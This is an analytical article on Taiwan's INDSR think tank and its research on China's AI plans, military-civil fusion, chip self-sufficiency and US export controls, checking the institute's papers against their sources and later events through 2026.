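# Taiwan's INDSR on China's AI strategy, military-civil fusion and semiconductors

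## The institute and the Chinese policies it studies

The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) is a defence think tank in Taipei. Its researchers study the Chinese armed forces, regional security, cyber security and military technology, and write for Taiwan's government and the public. Since 2022 several of them have written about how Beijing plans the development of artificial intelligence (AI), how it draws civilian firms into military projects, whether China can make its own chips, and how American export controls affect those efforts. Taiwan has more at stake in these questions than most countries because Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, the kind that large AI systems run on.

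### Money, appointments and independence

INDSR opened in May 2018. The South China Morning Post, on its topic page *Institute for National Defence and Security Research (INDSR)*, calls it Taiwan's top military think tank. It is legally a foundation, and the Ministry of National Defense supplied its whole endowment, with NT$50 million in 2018 and another NT$8 million in 2019.

The state also covers most of the running costs. According to INDSR's accounts for 2024, the institute took in NT$167.5 million, including a basic operating subsidy of NT$148.4 million (about US$4.6 million) from the government. Commissions and grants from the foreign ministry, the science council and the Mainland Affairs Council, the cabinet body for relations with China, added roughly NT$10 million, bringing the state's share to about 95 per cent. In its 2025 budget (*114年度預算*), the institute planned on a larger subsidy,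 NT$180.6 million out of a total income of NT$190.9 million.

The ministry also appoints all nine directors and all three supervisors, for three-year terms, and a panel of nine to twenty strategic advisers. The board picks the chief executive but needs the ministry's consent. At the end of 2024 the institute had 84 staff in four divisions. About half were research fellows of various ranks. The institute also trains serving officers. In 2023 it trained eight of general's rank and 32 of field rank.

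INDSR has nonetheless described itself as institutionally independent and nonpartisan. That overstates its independence in funding and appointments, but the description may still be accurate for the daily work, since researchers sign their papers and answer for them by name. The accounts contain no sign of the ministry editing anyone's conclusions, though such editing would be unlikely to appear there. Bias is more likely in the choice of questions. The researchers' job is to advise a government on an army that may one day attack it, and they tend to ask first what a Chinese programme means for Taiwan's defence.

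### What the researchers publish

INDSR publishes its longest work in three annual reports, which cover Indo-Pacific security, the politics and armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and trends in defence technology. In 2024 the report on the party and its army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had 17 chapters, and the technology report had 12. INDSR posts the annual reports on its website and sends its publications to the National Security Council, the defence ministry and the legislature.

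*Defense Strategy and Assessment* (戰略與評估) is the institute's academic journal. It accepts outside submissions, which reviewers read without knowing who wrote them. The journal is meant to come out twice a year, but it published only one issue in 2024, with three articles, including one on the PLA's adoption of AI.

The National Defense and Security Biweekly is quicker and looser. Issue 81, of June 2023, has 19 short articles on subjects including the G7 summit, China's AI chips and a broken undersea cable off Taiwan's Matsu islands. Each article reports the news, explains what it means for security, and then forecasts where things are heading, which readers can check against later events. The publisher states on the cover of INDSR's *國防安全雙週報* (2023), the Chinese title of the series, that the contents are the authors' opinions and do not represent the institute's position.

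In August 2023 INDSR merged the Biweekly into an online series of quick commentaries, but the title was in use again by July 2025. In the 2025 PLA report, Wang Shiow-wen's (王綉雯) chapter on how Beijing moves civilian AI into military use, *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (2025), cites issue 91 from that month.

INDSR does not make all of its work public, so its open papers are only part of what its researchers tell their government. Its *國防情勢特刊* (2025), a November special issue on the threat of invasion and Taiwan's defence budget, is marked "restricted reading" on its cover.

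### Military-civil fusion and Made in China 2025

Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy of sharing technology, firms, people and money between the civilian economy and the military. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says in its summary of the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* that the goal is a defence industry like the American one, in which private companies sell advanced technology to the armed forces and find commercial uses for military inventions. Tianjin's officials, writing in 2018, also wanted technological self-sufficiency so that foreign export controls would do less harm.

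Wang dates the slogan to 2012, when Xi Jinping became the party's general secretary, and notes that Xi later made it a national strategy. The practice predates the slogan. In *“十三五”科技军民融合发展专项规划*, the national plan for fusion in science and technology during 2016–2020, Chinese planners credited joint military and civilian work over the previous five years with the BeiDou satellite navigation system, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and a satellite for quantum communication.

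Made in China 2025 is an industrial programme. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 8 May 2015 as the first ten-year stage of a longer effort to turn a big manufacturing country into a strong one. Its official advisory committee explained the reasoning in 国家制造强国建设战略咨询委员会's *《中国制造 2025》重点领域技术路线图* (2015): China had produced more manufacturing value than the United States for five years running, yet still trailed the developed countries in innovation and quality. The State Council picked ten industries and wanted each to reach a leading or advanced international level by 2025:

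- new-generation information technology, which includes chips
- high-end machine tools and robots
- aerospace equipment
- marine engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced rail equipment
- energy-saving and new-energy vehicles
- electrical power equipment
- farm machinery
- new materials
- biomedicine and high-performance medical devices

That deadline has now passed. INDSR authors Hsieh Pei-shiue (謝沛學) and Chai Wen-chung (翟文中) already expected American sanctions to keep the programme from its goals when they wrote *美國科技制裁對中國軍事發展的影響*, a chapter of the 2023 technology report.

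### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy. The plan sets three deadlines, each with a target for the size of the AI industry.

| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
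|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The AI plan acknowledges what China lacked in 2017, including major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. This is one reason INDSR's writing on AI often turns to semiconductors. The industry ministry (工信部) wrote its action plan for 2018–2020, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), to carry out the AI plan and Made in China 2025 together.

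### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA's aim in these policies is intelligentized warfare (智能化戰爭), in which AI supports or drives sensing, decisions and weapons. Chinese strategists treat it as the successor to "informationized" warfare, in which networks and sensors guide precision weapons. Hsieh and Chai trace the idea to a defence white paper of July 2019, in which the Chinese government described intelligentized war as only just coming into view. Preparations had already begun by September 2017, when the PLA's Academy of Military Science set up a research institute with its own AI centre.

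The expected advantage is mostly speed. Military writers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, interprets, decides and acts, and in which the faster side forces the other to react. Software that sorts sensor data and proposes options could shorten every stage. Wang groups the PLA's present uses of AI under intelligence analysis, communications, command and control, and unmanned systems, including drone swarms.

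Hsieh and Chai argued that the whole programme depends on hardware. In their view, trying to develop AI is futile for a country that cannot manufacture advanced chips, even if it has excellent chip designers.

### How an advanced chip is made, and who controls the steps

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries tiny switches, billions of them in an advanced chip. Engineers first draw the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which also simulates it and checks that a factory could build it. A specialist workshop then transfers the layout to a set of masks, which work rather like stencils.

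The factory starts with a polished silicon disc, called a wafer, and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto the coating. Developer fluid washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch the bare areas, alter their electrical properties or lay down new material. The factory then repeats the cycle with the next mask. An advanced chip needs dozens of these rounds, each aligned almost perfectly with the last, before the factory can cut up the wafer and test and package the chips.

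Manufacturers label each generation of this process in nanometres. A smaller number means denser circuits and more computing for the same power, though the figure no longer measures any one part of the chip. Hsieh and Chai count 28 nanometres and above as mature technology, good enough for cars, power management and much military hardware. Large-scale AI needs the leading edge, which was 3 nanometres when they wrote.

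Foreign companies have a grip on this chain at several points:

- **Design software.** Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor dominate the market. Hsieh and Chai call all three American, which is slightly off, since the German group Siemens bought Mentor in 2017. Its software remains within reach of American export rules all the same. Chinese suppliers exist, but Hsieh and Chai judged their products far weaker.
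- **Lithography machines.** The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest patterns, and it does not sell them to China. ASML in turn buys parts from hundreds of suppliers in the United States, Germany, Japan and elsewhere, and those American parts give Washington a say in where a Dutch machine goes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns.
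- **Materials.** Japanese companies lead in the light-sensitive coatings and several other pure chemicals. Hsieh and Chai put it in kitchen terms: America took away China's cooking tools, and Japan went after the ingredients.
- **Foundries.** These are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The most advanced belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A Chinese designer who loses access to them has to find a factory at home, and that factory needs the software, the machines and the chemicals.

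A shortage at any one point in the supply chain can halt the rest, so a government that wants to slow China's chip industry doesn't need to control the whole chain.

### Two readings of the AI plan

The same 2023 chapter shows why INDSR's papers need checking against their sources. Hsieh and Chai wrote that the 2017 AI plan does not mention military applications. They reasoned that civilian progress would help the PLA anyway, because AI has both civilian and military uses and the benefits would spill over. Two years later, Wang wrote nearly the opposite, saying that in the plan Beijing stressed military-civil fusion in AI and wanted the technology to support command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment.

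The plan's text clearly shows that Wang is right. Its third part has a section on military-civilian integration in AI. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council wants AI to strongly support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment, and other applications". ("Military deduction" is a literal translation of the Chinese term for wargaming and simulation.) It also wants regular channels between universities, companies and military industry, and common technical standards for military and civilian use. Elsewhere, the plan lists national defence among the fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025.

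The footnotes suggest how the mistake came about. Wang cites the plan itself, while Hsieh and Chai cite an article about China's AI industry and its effects on Taiwan, and seem to have relied on it. Oddly, their paper includes part of the missing section a few lines earlier. Its description of Beijing's hopes for fusion in AI, with two-way transfer of technology between military and civilian users, matches the plan's section almost phrase for phrase, but they attribute it to press coverage of a conference.

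The error doesn't undermine their main argument about chips, since an army with explicit plans for AI needs advanced chips at least as much as one that hopes for spillovers. But it misstates Beijing's intentions, because military use was an assigned task from the start. Wang also slightly overreads the State Council's plan when she infers that the three fields are the PLA's priorities for AI. The plan, which is mostly about the civilian economy, gives them as examples.

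## Chip self-reliance and US export controls, from 2022

INDSR's fullest study of the chip contest, *U.S.-China Technology Competition* (Charles CJ Wang 汪哲仁, 2022), came out in June 2022, four months before the toughest US export controls. Wang contrasted an American "preemptive strike" with a Chinese defence he called slow but steady.

Charles Wang starts from the political scientist John Conybeare's definition of a trade war, in which governments fight over goods and services by restricting trade in them. "Tech war" had no agreed meaning, so Wang defined it as a government's attempt to keep its technological lead by extending export controls from traditional defence companies to the whole field of technology, and by restricting the movement of goods, knowledge, technology and people to stop a rival from upgrading. The two kinds of war differ mostly in their aim. Two governments can settle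 a tariff dispute by buying more from each other, but it is hard to see what bargain they could strike when one wants the other to stay behind.

### Three American methods and China's "big push"

Washington began with tariffs. In June 2018 the Trump administration announced a 25 per cent duty on $34 billion of Chinese goods, including chips, and then kept adding to the list. Charles Wang found that China's exports of electrical machinery and equipment to the United States fell by 11.1 per cent in 2019. He argues that lost sales leave Chinese firms with less money to improve their products.

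Sanctions on individual firms target production. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, a register of companies that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. A year later it extended the requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest foundry, joined the list in December 2020, which ended its hopes of importing an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The Biden administration then turned to alliances, including a proposed "Chip 4" group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, to keep China from buying elsewhere.

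Charles Wang calls all this preemptive because China had so little to threaten anyone with. He gives these shares of the world market for 2015:

| Part of the supply chain | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chip design | 10% |
| Wafer fabrication | 7% |
| Packaging and testing | 12% |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | 1% |
| Materials | 3% |
| Equipment | 1% |

Without the foreign-owned factories, China's share of fabrication drops to 4.5 per cent, while the country was buying 58.5 per cent of the world's chips. These figures were old by 2022, and Charles Wang relies on them too heavily when he describes local manufacturers as still below 5 per cent. Elsewhere he gives a 2021 estimate that mainland China had 16 per cent of the world's wafer fabrication, apparently including foreign-owned plants.

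To explain why the United States acted so early, he points to Chinese firms' gains in finished products. Chinese brands' share of world smartphone shipments rose from 22 per cent in 2014 to 43 per cent in 2020, and American officials had already watched subsidised Chinese solar panels drive Western makers out of the market. They also feared that Huawei's 5G equipment would help Beijing to spy.

Beijing hardly retaliated, which Charles Wang attributes to China's dependence on foreign software, machines and chemicals. It spent money on its chip industry instead. Development economists call this a "big push", in which a state that is behind pours capital and borrowed technology into an industry over a short period to advance it. China's national chip fund raised roughly 100 billion yuan in 2014 and 200 billion in 2019, and more than half of the first round went to leading manufacturers. A 2020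 policy added tax breaks, with the longest and most generous for the most advanced factories.

He reports that provinces and cities planned to invest 2.3 trillion yuan, but his own table shows that he added up their targets for the size of the industry rather than planned investment. He also counts more than ten chip plants that stopped work, mostly because the money ran out.

Still, he concluded that China would keep developing its chip industry by avoiding the sanctioned technologies, expanding in mature chips and gradually replacing imports, and that the PLA could use some of the civilian chips for military purposes. He thought separate American and Chinese supply chains might form for products under sanction, which he called "one world, two systems".

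### Missing the targets, and missing people

By December 2022, China was far short of its targets for chip self-sufficiency. Made in China 2025 had called for the country to meet 40 per cent of its own chip needs by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. *中國二十大後半導體科技發展* (Fang 方琮嬿, 2022) gives an estimate of below 18 per cent for 2022. In 2021 China imported about $440 billion worth of chips and exported $156 billion worth. Fang also repeats a forecast that China needs 10 to 15 years to catch up in manufacturing, but this deserves little weight because it comes from a 2020 article in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party.

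Fang is mainly concerned about a shortage of chip workers. According to a Chinese industry survey, the industry had about 400,000 workers at the end of 2017 and would need 720,000 by 2020. Fang's shortage of 320,000 is the difference between these figures, which ignores everyone who joined in between. The shortage was real but somewhat smaller. Fewer than 30,000 graduates were entering the industry each year, so three years of them would still have left a gap of at least 230,000. This is close to the figure of over 200,000 that Charles Wang took from a later press report.

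The obvious remedy was to hire abroad, but new American rules had just made that harder. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of high-performance chips, supercomputer technology and the means of making advanced chips. It also barred any "US person" without a licence from helping Chinese companies develop or produce such chips. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Fang reported that some chip companies had begun recalling their American staff from China, and expected the rule to deter Taiwanese and other foreign engineers too.

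### The 2023 argument

A year later Hsieh and Chai drew the military conclusion, in their chapter on sanctions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The United States and its allies have closed off advanced chips, along with the software, machines, materials, specialists and investment that China would need to make them.
2. China cannot produce equivalents on its own, and its subsidies have led to waste and failed factories.
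3. Without advanced chips, China cannot develop the AI that intelligentized warfare requires.
4. Without that AI, the PLA cannot speed up its decisions in combat, and will be left reacting to a faster enemy.
5. The PLA is therefore very likely to fail in its aim of becoming a world-class force.

In their chapter, Hsieh and Chai wrongly attribute the chip restrictions and the rule on American staff to the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in the summer of 2022 and which mainly pays companies to build factories in the United States. The restrictions come from the Commerce Department's October 2022 rules, as Fang had reported. The difference matters because an administration can loosen its own regulations without asking Congress, as the Trump administration later did.

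The blockade was also incomplete when Hsieh and Chai wrote. Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI processors, could no longer sell China its A100 and H100, but it legally sold two reduced versions, the A800 and H800. Hsieh and Chai themselves mention these sales and describe Chinese buyers hoarding the chips while prices soared. Washington also banned the reduced versions in October 2023.

Hsieh and Chai stated that the controls would hold Chinese chipmaking at its existing level, but evidence against this was already appearing. They knew of press reports that SMIC had developed a chip comparable to 7 nanometres without EUV machines, but they noted its low yield (the share of chips that work) and high cost, and doubted that it would be good enough for AI. In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. Hsieh and Chai treated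 the launch only as a show of defiance, but a teardown soon found a 7-nanometre-class processor from SMIC inside the phone, which contradicts their claim about the controls. Wang Shiow-wen had made a similar misjudgement that June, writing in a Biweekly article on Chinese AI chips that 7 nanometres was still very distant.

Their doubt about AI was better founded. AI processors are very large chips, and defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. Suppose that half of a factory's phone processors work. On the simplest model, a chip with six times the area works only if all six phone-sized areas are free of defects, which happens 0.5⁶ of the time, or in fewer than 2 cases in 100. Manufacturers can salvage some defective AI processors by switching off the faulty parts, but a successful phone still does not prove that a factory can make AI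 processors cheaply and in quantity.

Wang Shiow-wen distinguishes between training a model on large amounts of data and inference, which means running the trained model. Training happens in data centres on the most powerful chips. The chips in drones and phones mostly do inference and can be much simpler. Her table of Chinese products includes 12-nanometre inference chips and 28-nanometre programmable chips for military and space use. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore affect large models for intelligence or command far more than it would affect drones that have to recognise tanks.

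The weakest part of the chapter is its direct evidence of harm to the PLA. Hsieh and Chai wrote that the Chinese military had seldom spoken publicly of intelligentization since the sanctions began, which they thought showed how much the controls hurt. The dates don't support this claim. Washington cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018, but the defence white paper on intelligentized war followed in July 2019, and the chapter's footnotes refer to PLA seminars on the subject in December 2019 and December 2020. If Hsieh and Chai meant the October 2022 rules, the silence had lasted less than a year. An army may also go quiet about a programme because it is going well.

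Even if every earlier step in the argument held, the last would not follow. Hsieh and Chai credit the PLA with major advances in missiles, aircraft and warships, none of which depended on AI. They also note that Germany created the Blitzkrieg by combining existing tanks, radios and dive bombers. An army without the best AI might be slower than its American opponent but still very dangerous to Taiwan.

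### The forecast softens

Chai and Hsieh (2024) later took a similar view. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, published in December 2024, they no longer predicted that the PLA would fail to become a world-class force. They wrote that China could not overcome its lag behind the United States in military AI "in the short term", but that the PLA could partly make up for it by concentrating on a few areas of excellence or by combining existing equipment in new tactics. In their view, the PLA remained a growing threat to Taiwan and its neighbours, and they expected its work on military AI to continue.

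They also attributed less of the PLA's difficulty with AI to chips, and more to two problems that more chips would not solve. The PLA has fought no recent wars, so it lacks combat data for training its systems, and data from public wargaming competitions may be too clean or wrong. Its commanders are also used to centralised control, while fast AI-assisted combat requires them to let front-line units make decisions.

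The revision is uneven, however. The conclusion is more cautious, but a few pages earlier Chai and Hsieh still write that without foreign technology, the intelligentization programme could not continue and Chinese fighting power would stagnate or decline. On SMIC, the conclusion relies on press reports from 2020 and 2022, though Huawei had by then been selling phones with SMIC's newer chips for over a year.

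### Beijing hits back

Charles Wang had expected Beijing to keep tolerating US restrictions without retaliating, but he was proved wrong within a year. In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, citing unspecified security risks. Tzeng Yi-suo (曾怡碩) explained in the Biweekly that Beijing chose Micron because South Korean and Chinese companies could supply the same kinds of memory, so a ban would do China little harm and would open a market for its own producers. Micron earned 57 per cent of its revenue in China in 2018, but only 11 per cent in 2022.

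In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Both metals go into specialised chips and optical equipment, and China dominates their supply. Hsieh and Chai read the move as a signal that China was willing and able to respond, but they warned that it could backfire. After Beijing held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Tokyo won a case against it at the World Trade Organization, and China gave up its export quotas.

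They nonetheless thought that no countermeasure would change China's weak position until it could develop and make its own chips. That view underrates the leverage China has from its metals. China needs its suppliers' machines, but those suppliers also need its metals, and it could use that leverage long before it mastered EUV.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Micron ban was a better guide to later events than the 2023 chapter. After the October 2023 ban on the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed another weakened chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 by demanding a licence, relented in July, and then agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and pressed companies not to buy it. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could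 buy the H200, a much stronger processor, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the American government.

Seven months later, very few H200 chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Even including Hong Kong, the total was a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). American licensing does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The department had extended its licences to a wider group of buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026), and three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce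 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Beijing had itself been blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. By August it was allowing some in under import licences issued case by case, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. Each buyer's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James thought the opening had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the home market.

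The government makes it easier for Chinese chipmakers to take over the market by keeping competitors out, so this is little evidence of how good or plentiful their chips are. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Two Chinese companies using their full H200 allowances would match that number, and most Chinese developers would prefer the H200 to Huawei's chips. Huawei's output has probably grown since. But if supply is still near that level, Beijing is accepting a shortage to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers, much as it did on a smaller scale with Micron. This is close to the separate supply chains that Charles Wang predicted in 2022, except that Beijing is now causing part of the separation.

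Hsieh and Chai had treated China's access to advanced chips as Washington's decision. By November 2026, Washington had approved AI chips for sale to China, but Beijing was rationing them and Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Reuters reported the halt in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), as did Bloomberg in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

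## Military-civil fusion and Chinese AI firms, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, after more than two years of strict American chip controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model. It came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent in a day. Wang Shiow-wen starts her chapter in INDSR's 2025 PLA report with Beijing's response.

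Xi Jinping promised heavy bank investment in AI companies, local governments subsidized them, and Beijing encouraged local authorities and state firms to adopt DeepSeek. In March 2025 the state planning agency announced a venture fund for AI, quantum technology and hydrogen storage. Wang gives its size as 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion). That overstates the state's commitment, because the figure is the amount of local and private money the planners hoped the fund would attract over 20 years.

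The "AI Plus" programme, which began in 2024, aimed to get AI into every industry. Wang thinks Beijing wants many applications to make up for China's weakness at original invention. She cites a Chinese state research academy's finding that Chinese companies had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025. That count reflects how many companies were trying, but is little evidence of how good their models were.

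AI Plus has since become part of the five-year plan for 2026–2030. As Wang wrote in the Biweekly of June 2026, the plan also favours AI chips, driverless vehicles and "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act for themselves.

Beijing also wants to control what the models write. In the Biweekly of May 2026, Liu Shu-ting (劉姝廷) described a "mainstream values corpus", a store of 30 billion items of official news, party theory and policy documents for training AI. A laboratory of the People's Daily website set it up in 2023 and included approved answers to questions such as how to regard the party's leadership. In May 2026 the website formed an alliance with universities and AI companies, including iFlytek and Zhipu, to expand it. Liu considers the corpus a threat to democracies because Chinese models, or foreign models trained on Chinese text, could spread official views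 abroad. Her evidence that companies use it comes largely from the website and the national data agency, both of which have an interest in making it look important.

### How a learned society connects firms with the PLA

Wang's main finding is about how private companies and the PLA meet. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), researchers at Georgetown's CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 different winners. Wang praises the data but points out that the study doesn't explain how the companies got the contracts. Part of her explanation is that China's national learned societies, though formally academic associations, bring together officers, state arms makers, universities and companies.

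Her example is the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, founded in Beijing in September 2012. Command and control means the systems commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces. The institute has over 13,000 individual members, 209 member institutions and 46 specialist committees on subjects from simulation to drone swarms. PLA Unit 93216, which develops and runs communications networks for the air force, chairs its 150-member council.

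The institute had registered capital of only 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, so it needed others to pay for its first conference in 2013. The sponsors included departments of the PLA's General Staff and General Armaments headquarters, the defence industry regulator and Norinco, a state arms group. Wang reasonably concludes that the institute had close ties to the military from the start. Her account of its origins is less convincing, because she links them to the 2012 party congress, which opened almost two months after the institute was founded.

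The conference has taken place every year since, and from 2015 it has run at the same time as an arms fair, where state arms makers and private companies look for business. About 500 private companies exhibited in 2025. The institute also runs a national wargaming contest, awards science prizes and publishes a journal. Wang argues that a company on the council learns early what the military needs, which helps it bid for contracts, while the PLA gets ideas that the state arms groups are slow to produce. She names similar societies for AI, automation and computing but examines only this one.

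### Grants, laboratories and contests

A more direct channel is Huiyan ("discerning eyes"), a grant scheme that the PLA's Equipment Development Department runs, normally twice a year, for universities, research institutes and private companies. A technology that still needs work can get up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000), and one that could go into military equipment within one to three years can get up to 10 million yuan. Even the smaller maximum is well above the average contract that CSET recorded for private vendors, about $170,000, so a grant could matter a lot to a young company. But Wang relies on a notice from 2021, and she doesn't report how many grants the department has made or how many led to equipment in service.

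Laboratories bring in researchers as well as ideas. Norinco's Qiyuan laboratory in Beijing works on AI from basic theory to finished applications. The Zhiyuan laboratory, which belongs to another state arms group, recruits postdoctoral researchers for military AI. The Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has a seat on the institute's council, trains doctoral students jointly with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

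The air force holds a contest for drone swarms, and a defence technology society holds one for military uses of language models. State arms groups also buy stakes in young companies. One research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the main state maker of military electronics, has acquired stakes in companies throughout the drone industry. Wang notes that the grants and contests closely copy American and European practice.

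### Four companies, and where the descriptions come from

Huaru (華如科技), founded in Beijing in 2011, makes simulation software, including a system for testing joint sea and air operations. In 2024 it broke the PLA's bidding rules and lost the right to sell to the military for three years.

Yuanting (淵亭科技), a company in Xiamen, sells models that draft military plans and analyse intelligence. One of its 2025 products combines DeepSeek-R1 with a knowledge graph, a database that records how people, places and things are connected. Zhongke Shitong Hengqi (中科世通亨奇), which came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, openly models its products on those of Palantir, the American company that supplies data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies.

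Baiyang (白楊智能) develops tactical decision-making software and is now applying AI to sonar. Its investors include an institute of the defence industry regulator. Wang gives its founding year as 2023 but also credits it with software that won a contest in 2020. That software probably came from a related company, Baiyang Shidai, which was founded in 2018 and has a seat on the institute's council.

Such slips are hard to avoid with Wang's sources, which are mostly company websites and reports by Chinese stockbrokers. Companies want to impress customers and brokers want to interest investors, so both tend to exaggerate. Some material is also out of date. Yuanting's customer list still includes the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which Xi dissolved in April 2024. Companies may also understate their military work, since secrecy may require them to leave out the most important parts. Her tables are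 therefore a good guide to what Chinese companies offer the PLA, but a poor one to what it buys and uses. She presents one table as evidence of fusion's results, though it mostly shows that companies are taking part.

### What council membership proves

Wang infers that the private companies on the institute's council must already have been working closely with the PLA. This is plainly right for a company like Huaru, but it is a guess for others. One council company manages hospital data, and Wang lists no military product for it.

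Some of the companies aren't meaningfully private. By Wang's own description, Datang Liancheng belongs to a state telecoms group. Shanxi Dazhong dates from 1956 and makes fire-control radar. Suppliers like these worked with the PLA long before anyone spoke of military-civil fusion, so their seats are little evidence of it. Wang also says that most of the companies other than established military suppliers are start-ups, but at least eleven of them were 15 or more years old in 2025.

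Huaru complicates her argument. It was still on the council in August 2025, so a company can sit on a body chaired by a PLA unit while the PLA refuses to buy from it. A seat is evidence of a connection at some point, but not of current sales, and still less that the institute caused them, because a company may get its seat through contracts it already has. One way to test whether membership leads to sales would be to compare how often council companies and similar companies that never joined appear among CSET's 1,560 winners, but neither Wang nor CSET has done this.

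CSET's method has the advantage of recording actual purchases. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total of known contract values | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Private vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

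Private vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the big money went to state companies. CETC alone won 90 contracts. The most successful private vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20. (It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives reportedly still own it.)

The contract notices can also confirm what brokers say. PIESAT, a satellite data company in one of Wang's tables, won a $572,622 contract for a data analysis and AI system.

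The CSET study has its own weaknesses, most of which McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. It omits secret contracts and counts a company as private if it doesn't describe itself as state-owned. They found that private vendors won 61 per cent of their recorded bids, about the same as state companies, and took this as a sign of real competition. This is weak evidence because the sample contains only organisations that had won at least twice, and each notice names only the three best bids, so a newcomer's chances could be far worse.

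The companies' locations are another reason not to overstate the institute's role. Most of the council companies are in Beijing, but only about 30 per cent of CSET's private vendors are. Many of the others are in Sichuan, Jiangsu, Shaanxi and Guangdong, and presumably won military work in other ways. Wang has identified one plausible route into military work, but has not shown how many firms use it.

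### Language models in the PLA

In INDSR's 2025 report, Hsieh Pei-shiue and Wu Tsung-han (吳宗翰) wrote a companion chapter on China's language models and their military uses. Wang's own chapter gives two examples of the PLA using language models. The PLA developed a chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, and PLA hospitals use DeepSeek in their administration.

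In *Artificial Eyes*, a study published by the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on both Chinese and foreign AI models. The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. Recorded Future thinks the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, but bases this on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool.

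DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. Tzeng Yi-suo argued in May 2025 that this openness could calm the AI race, since governments would have less reason to fear a rival's secret breakthrough. Open weights also make military-civil fusion less necessary, because the PLA can use R1 without a contract with DeepSeek or a learned society to introduce them, just as it used Llama without Meta's help. Export controls and a company's reluctance to work with the military do little to stop the PLA from using a model whose weights are public.

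### The 2026 arms fair

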